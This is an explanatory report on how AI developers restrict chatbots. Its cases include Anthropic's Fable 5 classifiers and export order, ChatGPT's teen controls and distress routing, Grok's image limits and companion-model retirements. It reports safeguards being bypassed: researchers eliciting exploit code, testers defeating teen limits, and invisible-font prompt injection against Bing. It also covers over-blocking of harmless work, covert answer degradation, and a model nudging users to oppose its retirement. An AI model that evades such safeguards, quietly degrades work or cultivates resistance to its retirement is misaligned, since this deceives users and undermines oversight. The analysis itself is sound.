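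The government had learned of a report by Amazon researchers who had bypassed Fable 5's safeguards and got it to identify several software vulnerabilities. In one case the model also wrote code showing how to exploit the flaw. Anthropic's first statement did not mention this code. Anthropic then gave the same tasks to other models. Claude Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 found the same vulnerabilities, and every model Anthropic tried, including the small Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the same exploit code. If these results are right, the bypass would rank lowest on the severity scale Anthropic later proposed, because it gave attackers nothing new.

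Anthropic worked closely with the government to train a new classifier against the technique anyway. It says the classifier blocks the technique in over 99% of cases, and that in a very small fraction of cases the model may still give information too vague to help an attacker. The new classifier also flags more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging.

Anthropic did not say how many more, so part of the gain may come from blocking more of everything. The 99% figure also covers only one technique, which the company had studied for two weeks, and altered versions may well get past the classifier more often.

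On June 26 the government let a set of US organizations use Mythos 5 again. It lifted the controls on June 30, and Fable 5 returned the next day. DW cites a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick saying the restrictions ended after Anthropic agreed, among other things, to detect and address security risks proactively. The company also promised to give government testers earlier access to its most capable models and to share new safeguards with them. Lutnick's announcement, quoted in Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*, referred to the "diversion risks now presented" by the models, meaning the danger that they could fall into the wrong hands.

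### The dispute over the order

Axios' *Trump's Anthropic crackdown rattles cyber defenders* (2026) reports that nearly 150 security leaders signed an open letter asking the government to reverse its order. Alex Stamos, a former Facebook security chief who organized the letter, told Axios that the government had set a precedent that "American models can't do defensive security research." The signatories argued that Fable was good at finding vulnerabilities, but that other models could reproduce the reported results. Some of those models are openly available, so an order to one American company can't keep the same abilities from foreign users.

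CyberScoop's *Cybersecurity experts don’t think Anthropic’s Fable 5 presents a unique threat* quotes Katie Moussouris, who has advised on international export controls for this kind of technology. She had read a copy of the research that Anthropic gave her, and called the restrictions "heavy handed" and "misguided." She thought the researchers had not reached any dangerous new ability, only the routine finding and fixing of flaws that makes such a model valuable to defenders.

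Officials reportedly reasoned that if American researchers could get past the safeguards within days, foreign adversaries could too. In *Two Export-Control Readings of the Fable 5 Suspension*, export attorney Loveless (2026) sets out the government's legal case. Export controls have always covered software and other intangible technology, and they exist to govern products with both civilian and military uses, such as a leading AI model. This is a good argument that the government had the legal authority to act, but it doesn't show that one narrow bypass justified an order of this size.

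A better reason for caution is that a narrow bypass might lead to a universal one, which would give the public Mythos's abilities. But this is true of any powerful model that relies on safeguards, and Anthropic argued that applying the same standard to every developer would essentially halt the release of new frontier models. Staff at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of Lutnick's department, tested the old and new classifiers. According to Anthropic, they agreed that both were extraordinarily strong. If so, the government's own testers thought highly of the safeguards that the order treated as inadequate.

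Even people who favor regulation criticized how the government acted. Senator Mark Warner accepted that export restrictions on AI models may sometimes be justified, but wanted a transparent process with consistent rules. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026) explains that the Commerce Department often sends companies private letters requiring licenses for particular exports, mostly for chips going to China. It calls the breadth of this order unprecedented and finds it unclear why the government singled out Anthropic. The Department of War had designated the company a supply chain risk in February, so some observers suspected that the government had other reasons for targeting it.

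On the public evidence, the order was out of proportion to the reported bypass. Officials may have known more, but outsiders could not check because the government had not published the order or its reasons.

### Narrower blocks in August and September

After widening what Fable 5's classifiers blocked in June, Anthropic narrowed it in an update on August 7. The company had blocked biology broadly at launch because it believed Fable 5 could significantly help someone develop a biological weapon, and because harmless and dangerous research can look alike. For example, scientists isolated toxic components of snake venom to develop captopril, a drug for high blood pressure. Anthropic estimates that waiting for a more precise classifier would have delayed Fable 5's release by weeks or months.

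In Anthropic's tests, the August update cut biology fallbacks by about 85% across its products. The update unblocks everyday health questions and lets Fable 5 help more with schoolwork and clinical tasks. Requests about virology, toxicology and molecular design still go to Opus 5, so Fable 5 remains unsuitable for professional biology research and drug development. Anthropic offers life science researchers a separate verification program with more permissive safeguards.

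The 85% counts all biology fallbacks, including any that were justified, so it differs slightly from the figure in the worked example. Anthropic didn't publish the number of fallbacks before or after the update. It checked that the new classifier would still "generally trigger" on harmful and dual-use research, but didn't say what share of those requests it catches. Outsiders can't tell whether the classifier got better at recognizing dangerous requests or Anthropic accepted a little more risk, though the company's description of new rules and new training data suggests at least some improvement.

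Anthropic had a commercial reason to hurry. In Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026), Joseph Perla, founder of a company that routes requests between models, says his users wanted to rely less on Claude, partly because of these interventions. The article covers the September 1 release of Fable 5.1, when Anthropic promised 85% fewer interventions on medical and biology questions and, for some users, roughly 60% fewer per session on cybersecurity. The biology figure matches the one from August, so it may describe the same improvement.

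Fable 5.1 also lets all users search source code for vulnerabilities, the kind of work that led to the June order. Anthropic kept a wide safety margin around more dangerous requests because the new model is better at hacking. Fable 5.1's classifiers produce fewer false positives than Fable 5's did at launch, but are still more likely to trigger than those on Opus 5.

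## Adding restrictions, warnings and automatic switching between models

A safety classifier checks the content of a request. Developers can also limit a chatbot according to who is using it, how long a conversation has lasted or whether the user pays. Instead of refusing a worrying message, they can have the system show a warning or switch to a different model. Developers can add all of these measures without changing the model's weights.

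| Limit | What triggers it | What the user sees |
|---|---|---|
| Cap on conversation length | A set number of turns, such as five in Bing in February 2023 | A prompt to start a new topic |
| Age check | The user's stated age, or ChatGPT's estimate of it | The teen version, plus an email and a prompt to verify age if the estimate caused the move |
| Blocked feature | A parent's schedule in ChatGPT | A message that the parent has set Quiet Hours |
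| Paid-only access | An image request to Grok's X account from someone who doesn't subscribe | A link to subscribe |
| Notice | A long chat or a homework request in ChatGPT | A suggestion to take a break or use a tutoring mode |
| Crisis message | Signs of self-harm or another emergency | A hotline number or advice to contact a professional |
| Switch to another model | Signs of distress in ChatGPT, or a flagged topic in Fable 5 | In ChatGPT, the active model's name if the user asks; in the Claude apps, a notice |

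### Bing's five-turn limit

After Kevin Roose's conversation with Bing, Microsoft limited chats to five turns, each consisting of one question and one reply. It also limited users to 50 turns a day, according to the company's *The new Bing & Edge*. After the fifth turn in a chat, Bing prompted users to start a new topic, which cleared the earlier text.

Microsoft said that very long sessions could confuse the model. A model's own earlier replies are part of the text it continues, so one strange answer makes another more likely. Clearing the conversation breaks this pattern by removing those replies. A cap on session length also works without a way to detect bad conversations, which helps explain how Microsoft could introduce it within a day.

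The cap affected everyone who wanted a longer conversation, and many users complained that Bing had become useless. Microsoft said that the vast majority of users found their answers within five turns and that only about 1% of conversations had 50 or more messages. Five turns is only ten messages, so the 1% figure doesn't show how many conversations the cap cut short.

Microsoft soon began relaxing the limit. Tom's Hardware's *Microsoft is Slowly Bringing Bing Chat Back* reports that the company raised it to six turns per session and 60 per day the following Tuesday. By June 1, users had 30 turns per conversation and 300 per day, according to Windows Central's *Bing Chat increases turn limit to 30*.

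The cap did more to stop conversations from drifting than to stop people who wanted the old behavior back. Some users could still bring out Bing's earlier persona with special prompts. One website did this with text in an invisible font color, which Bing read along with the rest of the page.

### Switching conversations about distress

On September 2, 2025, OpenAI announced in *Building more helpful ChatGPT experiences for everyone* that it would soon send some conversations with signs of acute distress to a reasoning model, whichever model the user had picked. In its tests, reasoning models had followed safety guidelines more consistently and had been harder to manipulate.

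When OpenAI began testing the system later that month, people who had chosen GPT-4o noticed and objected. Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, explained that the system decides message by message whether to switch models, that the switch is temporary, and that ChatGPT will say which model is active when asked (Willison, 2025). A user who doesn't ask could easily miss the switch.

On October 3, OpenAI started using the retrained GPT-5 Instant for many of these messages instead. OpenAI's *Keeping Users Safe in the Age of AI* (2025) gives speed as the reason. A reasoning model may answer more carefully, but it takes longer to respond to a person in crisis.

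OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) reports that unwanted answers fell by 65% to 80%. The range comes from estimates of real traffic, which the company supplemented with clinicians' ratings and an automated test:

| Subject | Fall in unwanted answers in real traffic, compared with GPT-5 in August | Fall in clinicians' ratings, compared with GPT-4o | Acceptable answers on the automated test, August and October GPT-5 |
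|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis, mania and similar symptoms | 65% | 39% | 27% and 92% |
| Suicide and self-harm | 65% | 52% | 77% and 91% |
| Emotional reliance on ChatGPT | About 80% | 42% | 50% and 97% |

For each subject, OpenAI wrote a detailed guide to good and bad answers. It used these guides to train the model and to track its performance, so the figures mainly measure how well ChatGPT follows OpenAI's guides. More than 170 clinicians contributed to the wider project, which makes the guides more credible. But when clinicians judged whether the same answers were desirable, they agreed only 71% to 77% of the time.

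The automated test used conversations OpenAI had chosen as likely to produce bad answers, so the August model's 73% failure rate does not apply to ordinary conversations about psychosis or mania. Failures fell by about 89% on that test, compared with 65% in real traffic. One likely reason is that OpenAI built the test around the old model's weaknesses, where there was the most room for improvement.

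To measure real traffic, OpenAI first has to find the relevant conversations. It estimated that in a given week 0.07% of users showed possible signs of psychosis or mania, and 0.15% had conversations with explicit indicators of possible suicidal planning or intent. With a billion weekly users, 0.15% would be 1.5 million people. OpenAI accepts some false positives to catch enough of these conversations. The 65% figure excludes any conversations its system misses, and the model may be least likely to notice distress in those.

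The figures also don't show how much the switching helped, because OpenAI retrained the model, expanded access to hotlines and added break reminders around the same time. They measure ChatGPT's answers, not whether more people got help.

A later update gave the model short "safety summaries" of relevant earlier context. OpenAI reports that safe responses from GPT-5.5 Instant improved by 39% in suicide and self-harm cases and by 52% in cases about harming others. The summaries scored 4.93 out of 5 for relevance but 4.34 for factual accuracy, so a mistaken summary could lead the model to misread a user.

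### ChatGPT's limits for teenagers

OpenAI introduced parental controls in September 2025. A parent can link their account to a teenager's, make ChatGPT unavailable at certain hours, switch off features such as memory, and receive alerts about possible self-harm. The teenager has to agree to the link and can undo it at any time.

These controls do nothing about teenagers who register as adults. OpenAI's *Our approach to age prediction* (January 20, 2026) announced a system that estimates whether an account belongs to someone under 18, using signals such as the topics they discuss and the times of day they use ChatGPT. OpenAI had said in October 2025 that it would treat users as minors when it was unsure of their age. According to OpenAI's *Age prediction in ChatGPT*, users moved to the teen version get an email and a prompt to verify their age, and adults who do so get the normal version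 back.

On August 18, 2026, the company bundled its protections under a new name, as OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT for Teens* (2026) explains. The children's advocacy group Common Sense Media had already begun testing ChatGPT's teen accounts, and it repeated the tests after the launch. Common Sense Media's *ChatGPT for Teens* covers more than 4,000 prompts between July and September and rates the product an "Unacceptable Risk" for anyone under 18. Some limits held, but testers got around several others with little effort:

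| Limit | Result |
|---|---|
| Block on explicit sexual and romantic roleplay | ChatGPT refused these requests both before and after the launch |
| Block on violent roleplay | ChatGPT sometimes said it would not act out a scene and then did |
| Age prediction | Accounts registered to 19-year-olds stayed in the adult version through about 1,000 prompts over seven days, even after testers said they were 13 |
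| Quiet Hours | The app locked, but changing the device's time zone unlocked it |
| Study Hours, when new chats start in a tutoring mode | Testers deleted the "@study" tag from the message box, and ChatGPT completed every assignment |

In the age prediction test, ChatGPT sometimes acknowledged in its answers that the user was 13, but the separate system that assigns accounts to the teen version didn't act on this information. A parent who saw such an answer might reasonably assume that the teen protections were on. However, a week is a short trial for a system that relies on patterns of use, and the testers could only imitate a child's habits.

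The evidence on parental alerts is harder to interpret. Testers created more than a dozen new teen accounts, linked them to parents and wrote explicitly about suicide, self-harm or disordered eating for up to an hour, but no parent received an alert. In separate tests lasting weeks, parents received four alerts, including two after the launch that arrived within an hour. Common Sense Media concludes that alerts depend on a long history of worrying conversations rather than on how serious a single conversation is.

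OpenAI replied that accounts must be linked for about three hours before alerts work, a requirement it added to its help page only afterward. Only some of the new test accounts had been linked that long, and Common Sense Media doesn't say how many. The accounts that produced alerts had presumably also been linked for weeks, so the tests don't fully separate the two explanations. Either way, a parent who links an account because of an emergency that evening may not get an alert.

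### Crisis messages

Child psychiatrists working with Common Sense Media decided in advance that 201 of its mental health prompts called for a hotline, a professional or another medical resource. The testers sent these prompts from 13-year-olds' accounts before and after the launch:

| The answer included | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| A crisis hotline | 33% | 23% |
| A specific kind of health professional | 68% | 58% |
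| Any of the resources the testers counted | 77% | 74% |
| Advice to involve a trusted adult | 87% | 94% |

The averages combine large increases with large decreases. ChatGPT named a hotline in 63% of its answers about depression before the launch and in 3% afterward. For substance use, the share rose from 4% to 58%. ChatGPT also offered crisis resources in response to 27 of 30 prompts about ADHD, none of which needed them.

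The teen settings may not have caused these changes. OpenAI could have updated the underlying model between the two rounds of testing, and Common Sense Media acknowledges that it can't separate the effects of any such update from those of the settings. It also didn't measure how consistently its reviewers scored the answers.

These results don't necessarily contradict the improvement OpenAI reported a year earlier. The model had changed since then, and OpenAI had graded each answer against its guides, while Common Sense Media checked for particular elements. Common Sense Media's clinical reviewers considered much of the advice sound, and in some areas better than before the launch. But a thoughtful answer without a phone number may not be enough for someone who needs to call immediately.

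### Whether warnings change what people do

A warning is easy to add, but it leaves the user free to continue, so its value depends on how people react. ChatGPT's homework reminder, which suggests the tutoring mode when a student seems to be taking a shortcut, appeared in 91% of Common Sense Media's test runs. ChatGPT completed the assignment in all 80 runs, compared with about 80% of runs before the launch. The reminder may have replaced occasional refusals, which would make the new version more permissive.

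But the testers were trying to get the homework done, so they were never going to take the suggestion. Some real students might take it. OpenAI could find out by showing the reminder to a random half of the students who trigger it and comparing how many in each half use the tutoring mode.

Testers saw only two break reminders in nearly 2,000 prompts, both in chats of more than 150 messages. They saw none during three-hour sessions in which they sent close to 400 prompts across different chats. The system seems to count messages within each chat, so a teenager who keeps opening new ones may never see a reminder.

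Most Claude Code users kept the lower default reasoning effort despite a startup notice, which is some evidence from real users that notices may not change what people do. That notice concerned a software setting, so people might pay more attention to a warning about their safety. But Common Sense Media worries that teenagers who keep seeing crisis messages they don't need will stop reading them.

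### Character.AI's ban for minors

Character.AI, a service where people talk to invented characters, removed open-ended chat for users under 18. It announced on October 29, 2025, while facing lawsuits over harm to minors, that the change would take effect by November 25. Until then, it limited these users to two hours of chat a day and planned to reduce that further. After the change, they could still use the characters in other ways, such as making videos and stories.

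A ban like this avoids the difficulty of judging each conversation, but it makes the age check much more important. Character.AI said it would combine its own age estimates with outside tools, including Persona, the identity service that OpenAI also uses. A 15-year-old mistaken for an adult would keep the full product, without the protections designed for minors. ChatGPT's age prediction failed in Common Sense Media's tests, so the concern is realistic, though Character.AI's system may have worked better.

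### Grok's image limits

xAI restricted Grok's image editing several times in early 2026, and each time it left another way to make the same images. In late December 2025, X users had begun replying to photos of women with requests such as "put her in a bikini," and Grok posted the edited pictures publicly. Some of the photos showed children. Reuters counted 102 attempts to put women in bikinis within ten minutes on January 2. A separate 24-hour analysis a few days later estimated that Grok was producing 6,700 sexually suggestive or nudified images an hour.

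On January 9, xAI stopped Grok's X account from posting images for people who didn't pay, and sent them a link to subscribe. This reduced the number of people who could publish Grok's images through a public reply. But subscribers could continue, and everyone else could still use the "Edit image" button on X or Grok's own website and app. The restriction also didn't address whether the person in the photo had consented.

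On January 14, xAI announced that X users could no longer use Grok to show real people in revealing clothing, but verified X users and people using the separate app could still make these images. By March 19, the company had restricted image generation on Grok's website and app to paying subscribers as well, but people were still creating sexual deepfakes with Grok in June.

xAI would have needed to apply the same rule to every product that used the image model. Its age checks were weak too. Common Sense Media (2026) reported on January 27 that Grok did a poor job of identifying users under 18 and often produced sexual and violent material.

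### Fable 5's hidden safeguard

People could see Grok's limits and report the gaps. But when Anthropic released Fable 5 on June 9, 2026, one of its safeguards gave users no sign that it had been triggered. This safeguard made Fable 5 answer less capably when requests involved developing frontier language models, such as building the systems that train them or designing specialized chips.

The blogger Zvi, in *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, quotes the original description of three methods Anthropic could use: altering the prompt, pushing the model's internal activity in a chosen direction with "steering vectors," or applying a small trained addition to the weights, as LoRA does. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), early prototypes of these methods caused repeated reasoning failures and what the company called "apparent distress" in the model. Anthropic says the version it launched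 did not increase signs of distress.

The company expected the safeguard to affect about 0.03% of traffic, mostly from fewer than 0.1% of organizations. Those organizations could still have a large share of their requests affected. If they made up 0.1% of customers and sent an average amount of traffic, that share would be up to 30%. AI developers probably send far more traffic than the average customer, so the true share was likely lower.

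Anthropic restricted these requests because it worried about speeding up other developers whose models might pose similar risks with weaker safeguards. It hid the restriction because a visible safeguard has to withstand probing, which takes time to get right. In a statement that Willison reproduces, the company said it could target an invisible safeguard more narrowly and release it quickly "with very few false positives."

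Researchers objected within hours. In *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5*, Goldman (2026) quotes Nathan Lambert, who works on open models, calling the policy "appalling," and Dean Ball, a former White House adviser, calling it "secret sabotage." Ball thought it strengthened the argument that companies use safety as an excuse for monopolistic behavior. Jeremy Howard of the research group Fast AI pointed out that Anthropic would keep using its best model for frontier research while weakening it for others. Understanding AI's *Anthropic's Fable is the most locked-down public model we've ever seen* reports that critics also worried that it would harm academic research.

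Howard's objection applies to any restriction of this kind, including a visible one. When the restriction is secret, users also can't tell a deliberately weakened answer from the model's best attempt. A researcher might abandon a good idea because Fable 5 wrote poor code for it, or publish test results that underestimate what the model can do.

Anthropic's results on Terminal-Bench, a set of programming tasks, show how it helps testers to know when a safeguard has been triggered. Fable 5 scored 84.3%, while Mythos 5, which has the same weights but fewer safeguards, scored 88%. Anthropic reported that 20.9% of Fable 5's attempts triggered a safeguard and continued on Opus 4.8, which likely explains the gap. An outside tester who encountered the hidden safeguard would have seen only the lower score.

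Anthropic reversed the decision on June 10, the day after the release, and apologized for making "the wrong tradeoff." Flagged requests would now visibly fall back to Opus 4.8, as flagged biology requests did. Anthropic warned that users might get more false positives while it refined the new classifiers, which is consistent with its claim that a hidden safeguard could be narrower.

Anthropic's case for hiding the safeguard was still weak. It had disclosed the policy in the system card, so rival developers knew to look for it. A well-funded rival could compare Fable 5's answers with another model's and notice the drop in quality, while a student or a small laboratory probably couldn't. Hiding the safeguard also made its mistakes harder to correct. People complained about Fable 5's biology blocks because they could see them, but a user who received a weakened answer by mistake wouldn't have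 known to report it.

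## Changing a chatbot's personality and retiring old models

Changing a chatbot's personality affects nearly every reply, while most restrictions affect a small share of conversations. People attached to a chatbot may experience the change as a loss, and they may lose the chatbot altogether when the developer retires its underlying model.

### How developers set a persona

A developer usually starts by writing rules for how the chatbot should behave. Staff or a language model can then write prompts that test each rule, along with replies that follow it, and the chatbot learns from these replies during fine-tuning. In reinforcement learning, a second model can score how well each new reply follows the rules. For example, if the rule is to be warm without flattering people and a user shares a weak poem, a friendly reply that points out the weak lines should score higher than one that calls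 the poem a masterpiece.

OpenAI's Model Spec includes short examples of good and bad replies. In one, described in *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026), a user wants a business plan for a tobacco company. The good reply provides the plan, while the bad one first raises ethical questions. OpenAI doesn't publish its full training method, and says personality and safety limits often require different techniques.

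After training, the developer can adjust the tone through the system prompt, and users can do so through style menus and custom instructions. OpenAI makes some defaults easier to change than others. Tone can shift in response to hints, so a user who writes in slang may get slang back, but the chatbot is supposed to depart from truthfulness and objectivity only when explicitly asked.

This makes it hard to tell whether a chatbot's behavior changed because of an update or because it was responding to its user. In August 2026, TechRadar's *ChatGPT has started dropping unexpected f-bombs* described ChatGPT swearing without being asked. The writer had used milder expressions such as "God damn" in the same chat, so ChatGPT could have been matching his tone. But his colleagues and people on Reddit had noticed the same thing, which makes an update more likely.

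A style that users select from a menu can also involve training, as with the "Nerdy" personality behind ChatGPT's goblins.

Researchers working with Anthropic described a more direct way to find and adjust a trait in 2025, called persona vectors. They gave a model pairs of opposite instructions, such as to flatter the user or to be candid, and recorded its internal activity while it answered the same questions. The vector for a trait is the difference between the two averages:

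v = average activity in replies with the trait − average activity in replies without it

To weaken the trait, a developer can subtract some of this vector from the model's activity h while it writes:

h′ = h − αv

Here α sets the strength of the change. The researchers tested the method on sycophancy, "evil" and the tendency to make things up. Subtracting a large multiple of the vector weakened these traits but also made the models less capable in general. Adding the vector during training worked better, even though it pushes the model toward the trait. Because the vector already supplied the trait, training did less to build it into the weights, and the developer could remove the vector afterward. The vectors also helped identify training examples that would push a model toward a trait. The two models had only 7 and 8 billion weights, so the results don't show how well the method works on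 the largest chatbots.

### The October 2026 revision of the Model Spec

On October 29, 2026, OpenAI changed its written guidelines for models. *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* explains that models need good judgment in situations their instructions don't address. OpenAI built the new version around five values: serving what people actually intend, minimizing harm, being honest and open, helping people make their own choices, and acting with care.

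OpenAI retired most of its detailed style guidance for ChatGPT, the biggest change to the chatbot's persona. An earlier version of the Model Spec, described in OpenAI's *Sharing the latest Model Spec*, had a section called "Be approachable" that set a warm and empathetic default style. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), style should now adapt to what people prefer. Users can still ask the model to argue for a particular view, but it shouldn't adopt a view just to please them.

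That distinction is sensible, but training a model to make it may be hard. The model has to infer from memories and past chats that someone likes a gentle tone, without also inferring that they like agreement. In Bhattacharjee and colleagues' tests, a short user profile was enough to increase unjustified agreement.

In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) compares the old and new texts and points out that "love humanity" and "be curious" no longer have their own sections. He objects to OpenAI calling this a removal of style guidance, since loving humanity isn't a matter of style, but he considers the new version similar to the old one in philosophy and practice.

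### What the guidelines can show about behavior

Public guidelines help users tell whether a chatbot's annoying habit is a fault or the developer's choice. If ChatGPT takes sides on a political question without being asked, the Model Spec shows that OpenAI didn't intend it. The document also includes promises about how OpenAI runs its own products, such as never using system messages in ChatGPT to intentionally compromise objectivity. That promise would rule out the kind of instruction xAI's staff added to Grok's prompt in February 2025.

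But readers can't tell from the document how ChatGPT behaves on a given day. OpenAI said in March 2026 that it usually aims to describe behavior up to three months ahead of its current models. Training can also produce the wrong behavior or fail to cover unusual situations. Even if a model followed every rule, other parts of the product could affect what ChatGPT does. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values* that OpenAI again acknowledged, when it released the October revision, that its models "do not yet fully reflect" the text.

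OpenAI has measured part of this gap. *Introducing Model Spec Evals* (Guo and Wolfe, 2026) describes a test of 596 short conversations covering 225 points in the version of the Model Spec then in force. GPT-5 Thinking graded each reply five times on a scale of 1 to 7, and a reply passed if its median grade was at least 6.

| Model | Replies that followed the Model Spec |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 72% |
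| GPT-5 Instant | 82% |
| GPT-5 Thinking | 89% |
| GPT-5.3 Instant | 84% |
| GPT-5.4 Thinking | 87% |

The newer models did better than GPT-4o, but partly because the test scored GPT-4o against rules that OpenAI wrote after training it. The two-point gap between GPT-5 Thinking and GPT-5.4 Thinking amounts to about 12 conversations. GPT-5 Thinking also graded its own replies, so its top score may partly reflect a bias toward its own style. The conversations were simple and text-only, whereas many complaints about a chatbot's personality come from people who have talked to it for months.

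### Replika's change in February 2023

Replika is an app made by the company Luka and marketed as "the AI companion who cares." About half of its users considered themselves in a romantic relationship with their companion. Subscribers could engage in erotic role-play until February 2023, when Luka removed the feature without warning.

*Lessons From an App Update at Replika AI* (De Freitas, Castelo and colleagues, 2024) traces the change to an order from Italy's data protection authority on February 3. The authority, worried that minors could reach sexual content, ordered Replika to stop processing Italians' data and gave its developer, Luka, 20 days to comply or face a fine. Luka tightened its age checks and removed erotic role-play worldwide. Companions that had flirted back now replied "let's change the subject."

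Some users described themselves as heartbroken or "in crisis," and moderators of a Reddit forum posted links to suicide prevention hotlines. On March 24, Luka let people who had signed up before February 1 return to the earlier version of their companion.

### Measuring users' grief

De Freitas and colleagues ran five studies of how attached people were to AI companions and how they reacted to changes. All the ratings in this table except closeness are on scales from 0 or 1 to 100.

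| Data | What the researchers compared | Main result |
|---|---|---|
| 101 Replika users from Reddit | Eight kinds of relationship | Users felt closer to Replika than to a close friend, but less close than to a close family member |
| 120 Replika users | The imagined loss of Replika and six other things | Mourning averaged 64 for Replika, 47 for a favorite brand and 75 for a pet |
| 12,793 posts on Replika forums | Posts before and after February 3, 2023 | Posts with mental health terms rose from 0.13% to 0.65% |
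| 320 users of AI companions | An imagined update that made the companion cold, or no change | Mourning averaged 51 after the cold update and 8 with no change |
| 302 users of AI companions | Two imagined improvements, or no change | Mourning averaged 21 or 40 after an improvement and 14 with no change |

The researchers express many of their results as Cohen's d, the difference between two averages divided by the typical spread of the scores. By convention, 0.2 is small, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large. Users expected to mourn Replika more than a favorite brand (d = 0.57) and less than a pet (d = 0.45). They expected to be about as disappointed by losing a favorite app or car as by losing Replika, which suggests the mourning questions measured something other than ordinary annoyance.

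The forum posts are the only part of the 2024 paper that measures reactions to a real update. The forums went from about 23 negative and 24 positive posts a day before the update to 141 negative and 60 positive afterward. The daily share of negative posts rose by 11 percentage points, while in the same weeks of 2022 it fell by one point (d = 1.84). This d compares days rather than people, so it doesn't mean the update had a large effect on the average user.

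Few posts used mental health terms, though the number rose from four to 63. Posts mentioning refunds increased much more, from three to 321. Two of the researchers read 100 posts that their software had classified as sad. Of these, 60 linked the sadness to changes in Replika, and 40 described losing their companion completely. In another check of 100 posts related to serious mental health effects, only 34 explicitly mentioned such struggles.

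*Alignment Is Not Enough* (2026) presents the fivefold rise as part of the first causal evidence that changing an app can harm mental health. But De Freitas and colleagues acknowledge that their forum data can't establish causation. Their causal evidence comes from the experiments, in which people imagined an update and predicted how they would feel. These experiments measured mourning and how much people valued the app, not mental health.

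The experiment with the cold companion also tested Luka's remedy of letting users return to the old version. When participants were told they could do so, average mourning fell from 51 to 39 (d = 0.44), still far above the level with no change. Among people whose companion hadn't changed, the same offer raised mourning from 8 to 16. The researchers suspect it made them wonder whether something had changed. Offering to undo an update may therefore worry people who would otherwise not have noticed one.

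Improvements could upset people too. People mourned a companion slightly more when it became better at understanding language than when it stayed the same (d = 0.36). The effect was larger (d = 1.01) when the improvement let the companion be "deeply in love" with more than 600 other users at once.

De Freitas and his team later extended the forum research to ChatGPT. Boles (2026), in *Chatbot attachment issues*, reports that they analyzed 54,861 Reddit posts from the 30 days before and after two updates. The share of negative posts rose from 13% to 38% after Replika's change, and from 20% to 33% after OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025. Among posts that expressed attachment-related loss, about 20% of the Replika posts and 15% of the ChatGPT posts also mentioned mental health.

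These percentages don't measure how many users were harmed. People who post on such forums are often heavy users, and satisfied or indifferent people have less reason to write. The software detects words like "depressed," which can't replace a clinical assessment. Some posters may also have been unwell or lonely before the update. Still, after this research, a company would find it hard to argue that nobody could have foreseen such reactions.

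### The replacement and retirement of GPT-4o

ChatGPT wasn't designed as a companion, but many people used GPT-4o as one. Wu (2026), in *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles*, reconstructs the model's history largely from OpenAI's own records:

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| May 13, 2024 | OpenAI released GPT-4o |
| August 7, 2025 | GPT-5 replaced GPT-4o as ChatGPT's default, and OpenAI removed the older model |
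| August 2025 | OpenAI restored GPT-4o after protests |
| January 29, 2026 | OpenAI announced that it would retire GPT-4o from ChatGPT |
| February 13, 2026 | OpenAI retired it from ChatGPT |
| February 17, 2026 | OpenAI removed chatgpt-4o-latest, the API name for the version used in ChatGPT |

GPT-4o was the default model for 451 days. During the launch of GPT-5, OpenAI had GPT-4o write its own eulogy, and the people who depended on the model did not find this funny. Users protested under the hashtag #keep4o, and the company quickly brought the model back for paying subscribers. *Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026) states that GPT-4o became the default again for these subscribers, but it was only an option in the menu. OpenAI later acknowledged that some users needed more time to move their work and preferred GPT-4o's conversational style.

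GPT-4o's return didn't fully restore the earlier experience, because from September ChatGPT could switch models during emotional conversations. OpenAI gave about two weeks' notice of the final retirement and said that only 0.1% of users still chose GPT-4o each day. ChatGPT had hundreds of millions of users, so that could still be hundreds of thousands of people. The share was low partly because free users couldn't choose the model.

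Wu collected 61,846 original #keep4o posts made on X between August 2025 and March 2026. GPT-4o mini sorted them by the reasons and demands they contained, and a post could fall into more than one category.

| Reason for keeping GPT-4o | Share of 22,879 posts that gave a reason |
|---|---|
| Trust, emotional support or a continuing relationship | 37% |
| Conversational style and quality of answers | 31% |
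| Users' rights and fair treatment | 29% |
| No equivalent replacement | 28% |
| Wider social or ethical concerns | 25% |
| Personalized help and shared history | 11% |

Protesters made demands in 27,560 posts. They wanted OpenAI to explain its decisions or take responsibility for them in 46% of these posts, and wanted access to GPT-4o in 42%. They asked for fairer transitions, such as longer notice, in only 12%, and for compensation or similar remedies in 1%.

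The posts came from 6,270 accounts, with an average of almost ten posts each, so the percentages describe the posts rather than the opinions of ChatGPT's users. People who welcomed the retirement were also unlikely to use the hashtag. To test the sorting by reason, one person and five models independently sorted a sample of 200 posts. They reached moderate to good agreement on the main categories, but Wu hasn't yet tested the sorting of demands in the same way.

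*Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (Lai, 2026), a smaller study of the August 2025 protest, found that users objected for professional as well as emotional reasons. One called GPT-4o "my partner in my creative business." Paying customers complained that OpenAI had taken away their right to choose their own tools. Better scores on programming tests do little for a novelist whose working method depended on the old model.

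### What users are owed

The argument for protecting users starts with their reliance on the product. A company gives its chatbot a particular manner, and it benefits when people keep using it. They build work habits or relationships around the chatbot, but they can't save a copy, so only the company can keep the old version running. If the company can foresee that a sudden change will hurt some users, and can reduce the harm at little expense, it should do so.

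This is a strong argument for notice, which is easy to provide and also gives people time to act. *Negotiating Relationships with ChatGPT* (2026) found that users try to preserve a companion through updates by writing instructions for its behavior or moving it to another service. Both are easier while the old version is still available to copy from. A paper summarized on OpenAI's developer forum in *What Happens When an AI Companion “Dies”?* recommends advance notice, a gradual "sunset mode," readable chat exports and a review of psychological effects before major updates. The paper relies mainly on public Reddit posts, so it can't show how much these measures would help.

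The case for continued access is weaker. Running an old model costs money and takes up computers and staff. Another objection is that a persona that harms some users shouldn't be kept just because others are attached to it. GPT-4o did worse than GPT-5 on OpenAI's sycophancy test and in clinicians' ratings of sensitive conversations. *Empathy Is Not What Changed* cites a researcher's warning that an emotionally attuned model can lead its users to oppose its retirement, which would make strong protest a reason for concern.

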